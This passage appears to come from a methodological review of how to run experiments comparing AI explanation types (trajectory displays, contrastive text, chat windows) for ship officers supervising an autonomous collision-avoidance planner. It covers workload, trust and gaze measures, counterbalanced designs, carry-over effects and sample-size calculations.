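| Contrastive text | 60 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Chat window | 50 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 45 |

The chat window has the higher average, mainly because officers have to type. If they give mental demand a weight of 5, time pressure 4, effort 3, performance 2, frustration 1 and physical demand 0, the weighted scores are 50.0 for the text and 49.3 for the chat window, so the chat window no longer has the higher score. The team should choose the scoring method before the trial and report all six ratings.

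Physical demand ratings can matter even in tasks that involve no typing. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) describes a study in which transparency raised NASA-TLX scores, mainly because participants rated physical demand higher. The original researchers thought participants might have experienced the extra reading as physical demand.

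Workload ratings are hard to interpret without the decisions that go with them. An officer who approves everything without checking the radar may honestly report a low workload, so a low score isn't necessarily a good result. Officers also fill in the questionnaire after the session, so their ratings may not reflect one frantic minute in a quiet hour.

Physiological measures can track workload throughout a run without interrupting it. *Neurophysiological Assessment of An Innovative Maritime Safety System* estimated workload from chief officers' brain activity in a full-mission bridge simulator, and also measured their reaction times and performance. Having a lookout on the bridge made the officers react faster and improved their performance. A trial of explanations could combine measures in the same way, though wearing head sensors is a burden for busy professionals, and the sensors do not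 show which part of the work was demanding.

### Where officers look

Eye tracking records where officers look and for how long, which can reveal a problem that no questionnaire would. Suppose officers have 60 seconds to decide. With the trajectory display, they spend 40 of those seconds looking at the radar and the view outside, but with contrastive text they spend only 25. The text leaves them 15 fewer seconds in which they might have seen the fishing boat.

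A long look at an explanation is hard to interpret, because the person may be interested, confused or just reading a lot of words. In one experiment covered by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, people looked at the display for longer as it became more transparent, apparently because there was more to look at. If researchers used gaze time to measure engagement, the wordiest explanation would score highest, and a spoken explanation would score nothing, however closely the officer listened.

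The time officers spend looking at the radar, out of the window and at other independent sources is a fairer measure for comparing explanation types. Researchers can also check whether an officer looked at the fishing boat before approving the turn. An officer who never looked at it is very unlikely to have checked for it, but looking does not prove that the officer noticed it, since people often look at something without taking it in.

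### Trust

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate statements such as "the system is reliable" or "I am wary of the system". The ratings describe an officer's attitude but don't show what the officer will do. A higher score isn't necessarily better, because officers ought to distrust a system that is about to turn towards a boat.

Comparing trust after sound proposals with trust after faulty ones is more useful than collecting a single rating at the end of the session. Suppose officers with a trajectory display give an average rating of 5.0 out of 7 after sound proposals and 3.5 after faulty ones, while officers with a chat window give 5.8 and 5.5. The chat window raised trust by 0.8 after sound proposals but by 2.0 after faulty ones, when trust was not warranted. With a single rating, this would have looked like a clear gain.

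Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance*, studied how trust changes during an encounter. Their 26 participants were seafarers, from third officers to captains and pilots, and half had more than eight years' experience. They watched simulated encounters in which a 225-metre bulk carrier had to give way to a container ship crossing from starboard. The researchers told the participants that the bulk carrier was autonomous, but an experienced operator was steering it according to a script.

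The bulk carrier turned to starboard early, at the usual time, or at the last moment, or it turned to port at the usual time. It always avoided a collision, but the port turn went against the COLREGs. After each run, participants rated their trust at five points, from the start of the voyage to the end of the encounter.

Trust rose slightly during routine navigation, fell when the ship chose and carried out its manoeuvre, and then partly recovered. The average ratings at the five points differed by at most 0.32 on a seven-point scale (3.62 to 3.94), about a fifth of the typical spread between ratings, though Song and colleagues describe the fall as sharp. Participants trusted the ship more when it turned to starboard at the usual time than when it turned to port. This is the only difference between conditions that Song and colleagues report as significant, though they also conclude that turning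 too early or too late reduced trust.

The fall in trust did not differ significantly between the manoeuvres, so trust may drop whenever the ship starts to act, even if it acts correctly. A trial should therefore collect trust ratings at the same point in every condition. Otherwise, an explanation that officers rate during the manoeuvre could look worse than one they rate afterwards.

Participants also rated all five points only after they had seen the ship come through safely. Their ratings for choosing and carrying out the manoeuvre correlated at 0.90, which may mean that trust was steady between the two or that people couldn't separate them in memory. The group sizes are also unclear, since the paper lists two groups of 20 but only 26 participants.

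The participants also rated five aspects of trust. A statistical analysis put four of them, including dependability and predictability, in one group and safety alone in another. Song and colleagues interpret the two groups as two dimensions of trust, the system's competence and the safety of the situation. But safety was also the only aspect measured by a negatively worded question, which asked how unsafe participants felt. Such questions often form a separate group simply because people answer them differently, so the wording may explain the split.

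The study did not vary explanations, and because participants could not intervene, it cannot show whether trust predicted when they would take over. A project listed on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, is designed to address that question more directly. Its participants first navigate manually in a bridge simulator and then supervise an autonomous voyage that includes a deliberately flawed decision. The researchers plan to examine how people detect and respond to the flaw.

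### Predicting what the system will do

Researchers can test whether an explanation has taught officers how the system works by asking them to predict its next action. The researchers pause a new encounter before the proposal appears, hide the planned track and ask what the system will do. They then run the planner and score the officers' answers against its proposal. This differs from asking officers whether the system seems predictable, because they may think they understand it when they don't.

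Officers can do well on a badly designed test without knowing anything about the system. If the planner does what an ordinary officer would do in 12 of 16 encounters, an officer who predicts their own choice every time scores 75%. Pharmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants who had learned to turn right and pass behind an approaching ship followed a decision aid much less often when it suggested turning left and passing in front. People with a habit like this may also expect the system to share it. The test should therefore concentrate on encounters in which the planner does something most officers would not.

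Contrastive explanations have an advantage in this test if the new encounters involve the same trade-offs that the explanations described. That advantage is fair if the aim is to teach those trade-offs, but the test should also include cases the explanations did not cover. A trajectory display may help officers decide during an encounter but teach them little they can use in the next one.

Prediction tests are the best way to examine Endsley's suggestion that explanations mainly build a mental model for later use. The team can give one at the start of the session and another at the end, when no explanation is on the screen. But an officer who predicts a mistake may not prevent it. They may correctly predict a turn of 12 degrees and approve it without seeing that it leads towards a boat.

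### What officers think of the explanation

Satisfaction ratings measure whether officers found an explanation clear, useful and easy to work with. They matter because officers may ignore an interface they dislike. Preference is slightly different, since officers can only say which explanation type they prefer after trying at least two. Novelty and fluent language can bias both measures in favour of conversational explanations, and neither measure shows whether an explanation was right.

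Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed professionals and students through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network. Of the 166 people who opened the online survey, 66 completed it, and about half of these were captains or officers of the watch. Respondents judged a simple encounter and then a crowded one from still images of chart and traffic displays. They first described what they would do, then saw the images again with an AI assistant's decision and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. The assistant's advice was always correct.

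The respondents were moderately favourable. They tended to disagree that the assistant was deceptive or suspicious, but were neutral about positive statements of trust. Their trust did not differ significantly between the simple and the crowded encounter, or by age or sea experience. Nobody rated an assistant without explanations, so the survey cannot show what the explanations added. It also cannot show whether trust would have fallen after bad advice.

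The survey also illustrates how to check a questionnaire. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the answers to different items agree. For $k$ items with an average correlation of $\bar r$ between them, it is approximately

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

The 11-item trust scale had an alpha of 0.91 after the first encounter, which implies an average correlation between items of about 0.48. The eight items about the explanation had an alpha of only 0.63, which implies an average correlation of about 0.18, and further analysis suggested that they measured three separate things. A single average of these eight items would be hard to interpret, so a trial should report them individually or use a better scale.

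Respondents rated how predictable the assistant's output was in one of the eight items. Jirak and colleagues reversed the scoring of this item because its answers ran opposite to those for most of the others. An explanation that made the assistant seem more predictable would therefore have lowered the overall score. Researchers should decide which answers count as good before they see the data.

The median respondent disagreed that the assistant had changed what they intended to do. Most respondents had already judged the encounters correctly and had no reason to change their minds, so this result may not mean that the explanations were unpersuasive. The written comments were more informative and raised concerns that a satisfaction score would not have revealed. People liked the idea of support for young officers, but worried that those officers would stop thinking for themselves and that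 faulty sensor data would lead to bad advice.

### Can these measures replace decisions?

Researchers disagree about whether awareness and similar measures can stand in for performance. The practical argument for them is that failures are rare. If 20 officers each see three faulty proposals, the trial yields 60 decisions about faults. If each officer also answers six questions in each of eight encounters, it yields 960 answers. Answers from the same officer aren't independent, so this isn't 16 times as much evidence, but awareness scores can still reveal a difference that the decisions are too few to show. The scores can also help show why an explanation works. Daronnat et al. note that better situation awareness is often linked to better task performance and more appropriate reliance on automation.

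The argument against relying on these measures is that awareness, trust and liking can all rise while decisions stay the same or get worse. In the studies described earlier, displays raised nuclear crews' trust in automation, even though the automation made them worse at detecting problems. Navigators who felt they understood the system were no more accurate than the others. Explanations made people judging loan applicants worse at resisting wrong advice.

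Both sides can be right, because more aware officers can make better decisions even when an explanation that raises average awareness doesn't improve decisions. Suppose 90% of officers who notice the fishing boat correctly decline the turn, compared with 20% of those who miss it. With the trajectory display, half of the officers notice the boat, so 55% decline. Contrastive text raises the average awareness score from 60% to 70% because officers know more about the planned turn, but only 40% notice the boat, so only 48% decline. Decisions get worse overall, even though awareness of the boat predicts good decisions in both conditions.

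The sceptics therefore have the stronger case when the question is whether an explanation makes supervision safer. The best substitute measure is whether officers noticed the specific fault, but it doesn't show whether they acted in time. The other measures are worth collecting to explain the result.

### Choosing one primary outcome

Winikoff's six separate tests carried a risk of false positives. That risk grows with every measure added and reaches about 40% with ten independent tests. The team should therefore name one primary outcome before the first session and base the main conclusion on it. Ideally, this outcome should be a measure that can improve only if officers' decisions improve.

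For most trials of explanation types, this means d′, which measures how well officers tell faulty proposals from sound ones. Trust, satisfaction and average awareness fail the test, and so does the hit rate alone, since officers can raise it by declining everything. The team should still report hits and false alarms next to d′, because d′ by itself doesn't show whether officers caught more faults. In a trial of encounters that leave only a minute to act, a refusal should count only if it comes before the latest useful moment that the experts marked.

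The team can then use the other measures to interpret the primary result.

| Primary outcome | Other measures | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Better | More officers knew about the fault | The explanation helped them find it |
| Better | More time on the radar, but no better knowledge of the system | The explanation prompted officers to check, and a simple reminder might work as well |
| No clear difference | Better awareness, but later decisions | The content may be useful but takes too long to absorb |
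| No clear difference | Higher trust and satisfaction | Officers like the explanation, but the trial shows no safety benefit |
| Worse | Higher trust and less time on the radar | The explanation may be encouraging over-reliance |

These interpretations are less certain than the primary result because several causes can produce the same pattern. For instance, if participants show better awareness but decide later, the next trial can test a shorter version of the same explanation text.

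## Assigning experts to conditions

Once a trial team has chosen its measures, it has to decide which officers will work with which explanation type. In a within-participant design, each officer works with every type in turn. In a between-participant design, each officer works with only one type, and the team compares separate groups.

Testing each officer with both types of explanation keeps differences between officers from distorting the comparison. Suppose six officers using the trajectory display would decide correctly in 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of encounters, and contrastive text would raise each officer's rate by ten percentage points. If the team splits them into two groups of three and the three best happen to get the display, the display group averages 70% and the text group 50%, so the text looks harmful although it helps everyone. If all six officers work with both, the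 ten-point gain appears in each officer's results.

Medical researchers call a study in which every participant gets all the conditions a crossover trial. In theory, it is as precise as a trial with separate groups and twice as many participants, according to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015). It is usually even more precise, because one person's results vary less than results from different people. This makes it attractive when participants are scarce. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, found that about 30% used this design and that it was particularly popular in studies that needed professional expertise, such as one with 14 medical professionals and another with five radiologists.

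This precision is easily lost in the analysis. Of the 83 crossover trials of glaucoma treatments that Li and colleagues examined, 60 presented their results as if they came from separate groups. A ship trial should calculate the differences between conditions for each officer, then report the average across officers. If an officer is called away after the second block, the trial also loses more than one with separate groups would, because that officer's comparisons with the third condition are lost.

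### Six orders for three conditions

Officers may improve during a session as they get used to the simulator, or get worse as they tire. If everyone started with the display and finished with the chat window, these changes would look like effects of the explanations. Trials usually avoid this by balancing the order across officers.

Three conditions have six possible orders. Using all six puts each condition in each position equally often, and immediately before every other condition equally often. *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* calls such a design balanced for first-order carry-over. Using only three orders (display–text–chat, text–chat–display and chat–display–text) would still balance position, but text would immediately follow the display twice and never immediately precede it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) used all six orders for three kinds of task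 in a study of how often people should check an AI agent's work.

The scenario variants have to rotate too. In the plan below, A, B and C are matched sets of encounters.

| Officer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Display, A | Text, B | Chat, C |
| 2 | Text, C | Chat, A | Display, B |
| 3 | Chat, B | Display, C | Text, A |
| 4 | Display, A | Chat, B | Text, C |
| 5 | Chat, C | Text, A | Display, B |
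| 6 | Text, B | Display, C | Chat, A |

Each explanation type is paired with each set twice, and each set appears twice in each block. To keep this balance, the team needs officers in multiples of six, and a replacement for an officer who drops out should take over that officer's row.

The plan has one flaw. In the first block, the display always comes with set A, so anyone who analyses that block separately can't distinguish the effect of the display from the effect of those encounters. The team can fix this by changing A to B, B to C and C to A for the next six officers, and again for the six after that. The whole cycle takes 18 officers, so completing it twice would take 36, two more than the 34 navigators in *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*.

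Fully balancing the order of conditions quickly becomes impossible as their number grows. Four conditions can be ordered in 24 ways. *A multi-mechanism partial counterbalancing approach for multi-session esports performance research in Counter-Strike* had 18 conditions, which can be ordered in more than six quadrillion ways, so it balanced only part of the order.

### What balancing cannot correct

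An officer who has read ten contrastive explanations may have learned that the planner gives a lot of weight to the traffic rules and little to staying on course. After the text is removed, the officer can still use this knowledge to judge the next proposal on the trajectory display. The results for the display then partly reflect what the officer learned from the text. This is carry-over, and balancing the order of the conditions removes it only if it is equally large in both directions.

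In the invented figures below, half the officers start with the display and half with the text. Among officers who have seen nothing else, text raises correct decisions from 50% to 70%, so the true effect is 20 points.

| What happens in the second block | Display, then text | Text, then display | Estimated effect of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone improves by 5 points | 50%, then 75% | 70%, then 55% | 20 points |
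| Officers remember what the text taught | 50%, then 70% | 70%, then 65% | 12.5 points |
| Officers have come to depend on the text | 50%, then 70% | 70%, then 40% | 25 points |

Balancing works perfectly in the first row, where practice helps both conditions equally. It fails in the other two rows, where recruiting more officers would make the estimate more precise but still wrong. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (Ho and Min, 2025) gives an extreme example of dependence: an imaginary opioid that relieves pain but causes such bad withdrawal that, in a balanced trial, it appears to make pain worse.

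The third row is a case of asymmetric transfer, in which people carry a strategy from one condition into another where it doesn't suit. *Can Adults Accurately Judge Child Weight Status?* used separate groups to avoid this. A ship's officer who has got used to asking the chat software about nearby vessels may be slow to resume checking them on the radar.

Officers will probably remember what explanations teach them. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested 628 people online on choosing suitable exercises. Explanations that compared the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made improved people's own decision-making skills more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice. These participants were learning the task itself, which deck officers already know, but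 the planner's priorities are new to officers. The study covered only short-term effects, but a half-day trial is short-term too. In *Transferable XAI* (2026), people who received explanations were also better at estimating an AI model's output on a related task.

More reassuringly, *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) found that the order in which people saw an AI model's outputs had only small effects on the quality of their feedback, both within a session and between sessions. But the study didn't vary the type of explanation, so it doesn't show what happens when an explanation is withdrawn.

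### Dealing with carry-over

Drug trials often include a gap between treatments, called a washout period, so that the first drug can leave the body. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* recommends crossover trials only for treatments whose effects disappear soon after they stop. A break between conditions won't make experts forget what an explanation taught them about a planner. In this respect an explanation is more like a vaccine, which Li and colleagues give as an example of a treatment that doesn't suit a crossover trial.

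Disguising the system won't help much either. Rosenthal and Carter put different coloured tape on their one robot so that participants would think they were supervising three and be less likely to apply what they had learned from one to the next. Officers might believe that each interface belonged to a different collision avoidance system, but they would soon notice if all three made the same kinds of manoeuvre.

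A better remedy is to analyse each officer's first block separately. No officer has seen another explanation type by then, so the first block is equivalent to a between-participant trial. With 36 officers, it compares three groups of 12. This analysis leaves out two-thirds of the data and cannot compare officers with themselves.

The team should decide in advance to report both the first block and the full results. Li and colleagues warn that testing for carry-over, then using the first block alone if the test finds any, gives biased estimates. The test is most likely to find a discrepancy when the first block's result is unusual by chance, and the team would then report that result. Ho and Min suggest comparing the effects in the first and second periods as a rough check. They add that agreement doesn't rule out carry-over, and in small trials a difference may be due to chance.

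Some researchers prefer to randomise the condition again in the second period, so that some officers get the same one twice. They can then compare officers who have the display twice with those who have it after the text, and any difference in the second period is due to carry-over. This is the most direct way to measure carry-over, but it uses scarce officers to study the method instead of the explanations.

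A mixed design limits carry-over by giving the chat window to a separate group. The other officers use both the display and the contrastive text, some starting with the display and others with the text. The chat window is the best condition to separate because it can reveal the most about the planner and takes the longest to learn. Carry-over between the text and the display remains, so the team still has to check the first block.

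If the main question is whether text or chat is better, every officer can start with the display, then half can move to text and half to chat. Suppose the text group goes from 50% correct to 68%, and the chat group from 54% to 66%. Both gains include the effect of practice, so neither measures the effect of the explanation alone, but the text group gained six points more. Comparing only the final scores would show a two-point difference, because the chat group happened to start four points higher.

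A first block can still influence how people respond to what follows. Ho and Min discuss an experiment by Clifford and colleagues on attitudes to foreign aid. Some people gave their opinion both before and after learning how little of the American budget goes to foreign aid, and others gave it only after. The two versions produced noticeably different estimates of the information's effect.

### Training to the same standard

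Officers need practice with each explanation type before the team records their decisions. Equal training times would favour the text, because asking questions takes more practice. Officers have to learn what the software can answer, how to phrase a question briefly and when to stop asking. If they do badly with the chat window after ten minutes' practice, the reason may only be that they are not yet used to it.

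Training every officer to a set standard avoids this, but the team has to define the standard. It could ask each officer for five facts about a practice encounter, such as the predicted passing distance or the vessels that the system has detected, and require at least four correct answers, each within 20 seconds. Rosenthal and Carter let participants practise their video game until they felt comfortable, for up to five minutes. That is sensible for a simple game, but officers may feel comfortable with a chat window long before they can use it under pressure.

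Training can also give away the answers. An officer who practises asking "Which vessels have you detected?" has learned how to find out that the system missed the fishing boat, so the display group needs an equally clear instruction to look for vessels without a green circle. Practice encounters shouldn't reveal the planner's priorities either, since Pharmer and colleagues found that telling people beforehand what a decision aid takes into account changed how they used it. In a trial with separate groups, those who finish training early can spend the remaining time handling the ship manually, so that everyone starts equally familiar with the simulator and equally tired.

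A few officers may never reach the standard. Excluding them would make the chat window look better than it is, because only people who were good at using it would remain. The team should set a maximum training time, keep everyone in the main analysis and report how many didn't reach the standard. A shipping company needs to know if, for example, a third of experienced officers can't use an interface after 30 minutes of training.

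### What fits into half a day

The illustrative budget below is for a four-hour session. Officers in every condition also have the trajectory display, which takes five minutes to learn. The text takes another 10 minutes and the chat window another 15.

| Minutes | All three types | Display, then chat | Chat only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome and briefing | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Practice in the simulator | 20 | 20 | 20 |
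| Training with the explanations | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Breaks | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Questionnaires after each block | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Closing interview | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| **Left for encounters** | **125** | **140** | **145** |

Each encounter takes 25 minutes, so only five fit into any of these sessions. That is too few for every officer to see both a sound and a faulty proposal with each of the three explanation types, which would take six.

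Starting the main encounters closer to the decision point could shorten them to 12 minutes each. The 24 routine two-minute encounters that keep faults from seeming too common take another 48 minutes. That leaves time for six main encounters with all three types of explanation, seven with two types and eight with one.

These numbers weaken the usual case for showing every participant all the types of explanation. Suppose 36 officers take part in a trial of three types. If every officer sees all three, each judges one faulty and one sound proposal per type, which gives 36 judgements of faulty proposals for each type. If separate groups of 12 each see one type, each officer can judge three faulty proposals and five sound ones, which also gives 36 judgements of faulty proposals per type. The within-participant design still has the advantage that the judgements for each type come from 36 different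 people, who serve as their own comparison. But its first block contains only 12 judgements of faulty proposals per type, so that block offers little protection if carry-over turns out to be large.

If the explanations are likely to teach officers something lasting, a half-day trial is safer with separate groups or with the design in which everyone starts with the display. The full within-participant design suits measures that don't depend on rare faults. It is also the only one of these designs in which officers try all three types and can say which they prefer.

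### When the novelty wears off

None of these half-day designs can show what officers will think of an explanation after a month. Jose and colleagues raised this problem with their own favourable ratings, noting that enthusiasm for something new usually fades. Officers are also slower with tools they don't know. A chat window might therefore get higher ratings and slower decision times in its first session than it would after a month of use.

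Explanations may also matter less as people gain experience. In Rosenthal and Carter's experiment, this may have happened within about three minutes of watching robots.

Repeated sessions would show both changes. Each officer would keep the same explanation type but get new scenario variants each time. Switching types would bring back carry-over. Suppose average satisfaction with the chat window falls from 8.0 to 6.5 out of 10 over four weekly sessions, while satisfaction with contrastive text stays near 7.0. A single-session trial would have wrongly ranked the chat window first. Officers might also ask four questions per encounter in the first week and one in the last. This could mean that they had lost interest or had learned which question mattered, and their decisions on faulty proposals would help to distinguish the two.

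Long studies are feasible with the right participants. In the Counter-Strike study, all 170 participants completed an 18-week programme with about half an hour of active testing per session. Deck officers who spend weeks at sea could hardly visit a bridge simulator every week, but they could do short sessions on a laptop if the ship's internet connection allows it. Even three such sessions with a dozen officers would show whether they still used the explanations after the novelty wore off.

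## How many experts a trial needs

Qualified deck officers are scarce and simulator time is expensive, so a trial team will want to recruit as few officers as it can. The number it needs depends on what it wants to find out. Four officers can find serious problems with an interface, but comparing how often supervisors catch faulty proposals may take more than 60.

### What four officers can show

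Small groups are good at finding problems that many people share. If half of all officers would misread a label, a group of four has a 94% chance ($1-0.5^4$) of including at least one who would. If only one in ten would, the chance falls to 34%. An objection can also be worth acting on no matter how few officers share it.

A trial with four officers gives only a very rough estimate of how often officers in general would accept a proposal. In the study by Jose and colleagues, all four accepted the proposal in each of the first two trials, but the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate in each trial runs from about 40% to 100%. The lower limit is the rate $p$ at which all four officers would accept 2.5% of the time, so $p^4 = 0.025$ and $p \approx 0.40$. In Trial 3, where one officer accepted, the interval runs from 1% to 81%. In Trial 4, where three accepted, it runs from 19% to 99%.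 These last two intervals overlap so much that the study can't show that officers in general would accept the Trial 4 proposal more readily than the Trial 3 proposal.

Jose and colleagues chose four participants to get early feedback and to match the size of related studies. That is reasonable for a first test of a design, but favourable responses from four officers are not enough to support their conclusion that the study demonstrated contrastive explanations to be "an effective and satisfactory method" for supporting supervision.

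In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2023) reviewed 220 user studies and found that 88.2% gave no reason for their sample size. In 68.2%, the conclusions went beyond the population studied, for example to people or users in general. The review counted consistency with earlier studies as a valid reason for a sample size, which seems generous when so few earlier studies had justified theirs.

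### The calculation for a paired comparison

The power of a trial is the probability that it will find a statistically significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of a false positive.

Suppose each officer works with both the trajectory display and contrastive text, and the team calculates the difference between the two scores for each officer. Let $\delta$ be the true average difference and $\sigma_D$ the standard deviation of the officers' differences. With $n$ officers, the standard error of the average is $\sigma_D/\sqrt{n}$. The result is significant if the observed average is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed average varies from trial to trial, but in 80% of trials it will be no more than 0.84 standard errors below $\delta$. The true difference therefore has to be $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$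 standard errors:

$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma_D/\sqrt{n}} = 2.80 \quad\text{so}\quad n \approx \frac{7.85}{d^2}, \qquad d = \frac{\delta}{\sigma_D}$$

If text raises the share of correct decisions by an average of 10 percentage points, and the officers' differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, then $d$ is 0.5 and $n$ is 31.4. Because the team has to estimate $\sigma_D$ from the same officers, a small correction raises $n$ to 34. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* reports an experiment with the same number of navigators.

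A trial of three explanation types involves three pairwise comparisons. To keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, the team can test each comparison at a third of that level, but the trial then needs more officers.

| True difference ($d$) | One paired comparison | Three paired comparisons | Two separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 officers | 20 officers | 26 in each |
| 0.5 | 34 officers | 45 officers | 64 in each |
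| 0.3 | 90 officers | 120 officers | 176 in each |

For separate groups, $d$ is the difference divided by the standard deviation between officers. The last column is therefore directly comparable with the others only if this standard deviation equals that of the paired differences, which happens when officers' scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5. The paired trial then needs 34 officers and the trial with separate groups needs 128.

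The hardest part is choosing $d$. A pilot study with a handful of officers gives far too rough an estimate. The team should decide what gain would justify installing the explanation and size the trial to detect it.

The budget often decides how many experts take part. Lakens (2022), in *Sample Size Justification*, lists limited resources as one possible justification for a sample size. If only 18 officers are available, the team can solve the formula for the detectable difference instead of the sample size, and report that its paired trial will reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 or more.

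A very small trial can also mislead when it finds a significant benefit. With 12 officers, a paired difference is significant only if the observed $d$ is at least 0.64. If the true value is 0.3, any significant result in the right direction will overstate the benefit at least twofold.

### Counting the faults that officers catch

Decisions about faulty proposals need more officers because each decision is only right or wrong. Suppose officers catch 60% of faults with one explanation type and 85% with another. The number of independent decisions each condition needs is

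$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $\bar p$ is their average. With 0.60 and 0.85 this gives 49. A rise from 60% to 70%, which would still matter at sea, takes 356.

Two decisions by the same officer are correlated, because a careful officer tends to catch both faults and a careless one tends to miss both. If each officer judges $m$ faulty proposals and the correlation between the decisions is $\rho$, the team has to multiply the number of decisions by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With two faults per officer and a correlation of 0.3, the 49 decisions become 64, which takes 32 officers per condition. This calculation assumes that each condition has its own group of officers, so comparing two explanation types takes 64 officers.

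Pairing reduces the number of officers needed, because differences in carefulness between them largely cancel out. If the correlation of 0.3 also holds between conditions, about 35 officers are enough when each judges one faulty proposal with each type of explanation. If each judges two with each type, about 18 are enough.

On these assumptions, the half-day plans for 36 officers described earlier differ sharply in power. If every officer sees one fault with each of the three explanation types, the trial has just over 80% power for a single comparison, but testing all three comparisons would take about 46 officers. If separate groups of 12 each judge three faults, each group provides 36 decisions, equivalent to only about 22 independent ones. The trial would then detect a rise from 60% to 85% just under half the time, and would need 27 officers in each group, or 81 in all, to reach 80% power.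 Separate groups avoid carry-over, but a team that can't recruit that many officers may do better to accept some risk of it and check the first block.

These figures are for the hit rate alone. The recommended primary outcome, d′, also depends on the false alarm rate, which the team must also estimate. If false alarms stay at 10% in both conditions and there are five sound proposals for every three faulty ones, detecting the same improvement through d′ takes about 96 independent decisions about faults per condition instead of 49. Using the short routine encounters to add 24 sound proposals per officer would reduce the 96 to about 58, if officers reject routine proposals as often as those in the longer encounters. They probably reject them less often, so the team should also analyse the two kinds of encounter separately.

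### Encounters are a sample too

Giving each officer more decisions only partly makes up for a shortage of officers, because an explanation's effect varies between officers and between encounters. If contrastive text helps only with misapplied rules, for example, a trial that happens to include mostly such faults will overstate the benefit, however many officers take part.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2016), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain how to calculate power when participants and the materials they respond to are both samples from larger populations. For a trial in which every officer judges every encounter once, half with each explanation type, their formula amounts to a standard error of

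$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_O^2}{p} + \frac{s_E^2}{q} + \frac{4\sigma^2}{pq}}$$

Here $p$ is the number of officers and $q$ the number of encounters. The standard deviation of the explanation's effect is $s_O$ between officers and $s_E$ between encounters, and $\sigma$ is the remaining unpredictability of a single decision. Adding officers reduces the first and third terms but not the second.

The table uses invented values of 10 percentage points for $s_O$, 15 for $s_E$ and 45 for $\sigma$. The last column is 2.80 standard errors, which is slightly too small when there are few encounters.

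| Officers | Encounters | Decisions | Smallest difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 8 | 288 | 21.5 points |
| 360 | 8 | 2,880 | 15.7 points |
| 36 | 8, each judged three times | 864 | 17.8 points at best |
| 36 | 24 | 864 | 13.0 points |
| 36, in three groups of 12 | 24, with 8 for each group | 288 | 17.8 points |

Tripling the number of encounters helps more than recruiting ten times as many officers. The design in the last row is the most useful because each officer still judges only eight encounters. Giving each group its own set of encounters reduces the detectable difference from 21.5 points to 17.8 with no extra simulator time. Judd and colleagues recommend this approach when each response is a considerable burden on participants, as it is in a 12-minute simulator encounter. However, the team has to build 24 encounters and get experts to agree on the right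 response to each.

Judd and colleagues warn that a common method, averaging each participant's answers and then running an ordinary test across participants, produces false positives because it ignores the variation between encounters. If the text had no average effect across all the encounters that supervisors might meet, a trial with 36 officers and eight encounters would still produce a significant result about 16% of the time. With 360 officers the rate would be about 54%, because the larger trial measures the peculiarities of those eight encounters more precisely. The method is acceptable only if the team limits its conclusion to the encounters it used.

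A team can also reduce the variation by making the encounters more alike, for example by using only misapplied rules in clear weather. As Judd and colleagues point out, this increases power but restricts the conclusion to encounters of that kind.

The sample sizes recommended in laboratory psychology are impractical for trials with long encounters. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for experiments that measure how fast people respond to words, for example 40 participants each responding to 40 words. If 40 officers each judged 40 encounters of 12 minutes, each officer would need eight hours per condition. Judging 40 still images at one a minute would take only 40 minutes, which is another reason to settle questions about wording before using the simulator.

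### When a trial finds no significant difference

A small trial will often find no significant difference between two explanation types. This does not show that they work equally well. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) call the inference that they do one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

*Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent* (Pandeva, 2024), a student study at Delft University of Technology, illustrates the problem. Pandeva asked 40 people to work with a simulated firefighting robot. The robot made some decisions itself, such as whether to send in a firefighter to rescue a victim, and passed the morally sensitive ones to the participant, who could also take back decisions the robot had kept. Twenty participants saw explanations of the particular case, and the other 20 saw explanations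 that included a general rule about when the robot keeps a decision.

The groups did not differ significantly in how often participants disagreed with the robot about who should decide, in satisfaction with the explanations, or in two kinds of trust. Pandeva took this to suggest that the two types of explanation were comparably effective, but acknowledges elsewhere in the thesis that the small sample may have hidden real differences.

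With 20 people in each group, a study has 80% power only for differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. It would miss a difference of 0.5 about two times in three. If the scores were approximately normally distributed, the published test statistic for trust in the robot's abilities gives a rough 95% interval from 0.4 standard deviations in favour of one type of explanation to 1.0 in favour of the other, so the two types may have been equally good or one may have been much better.

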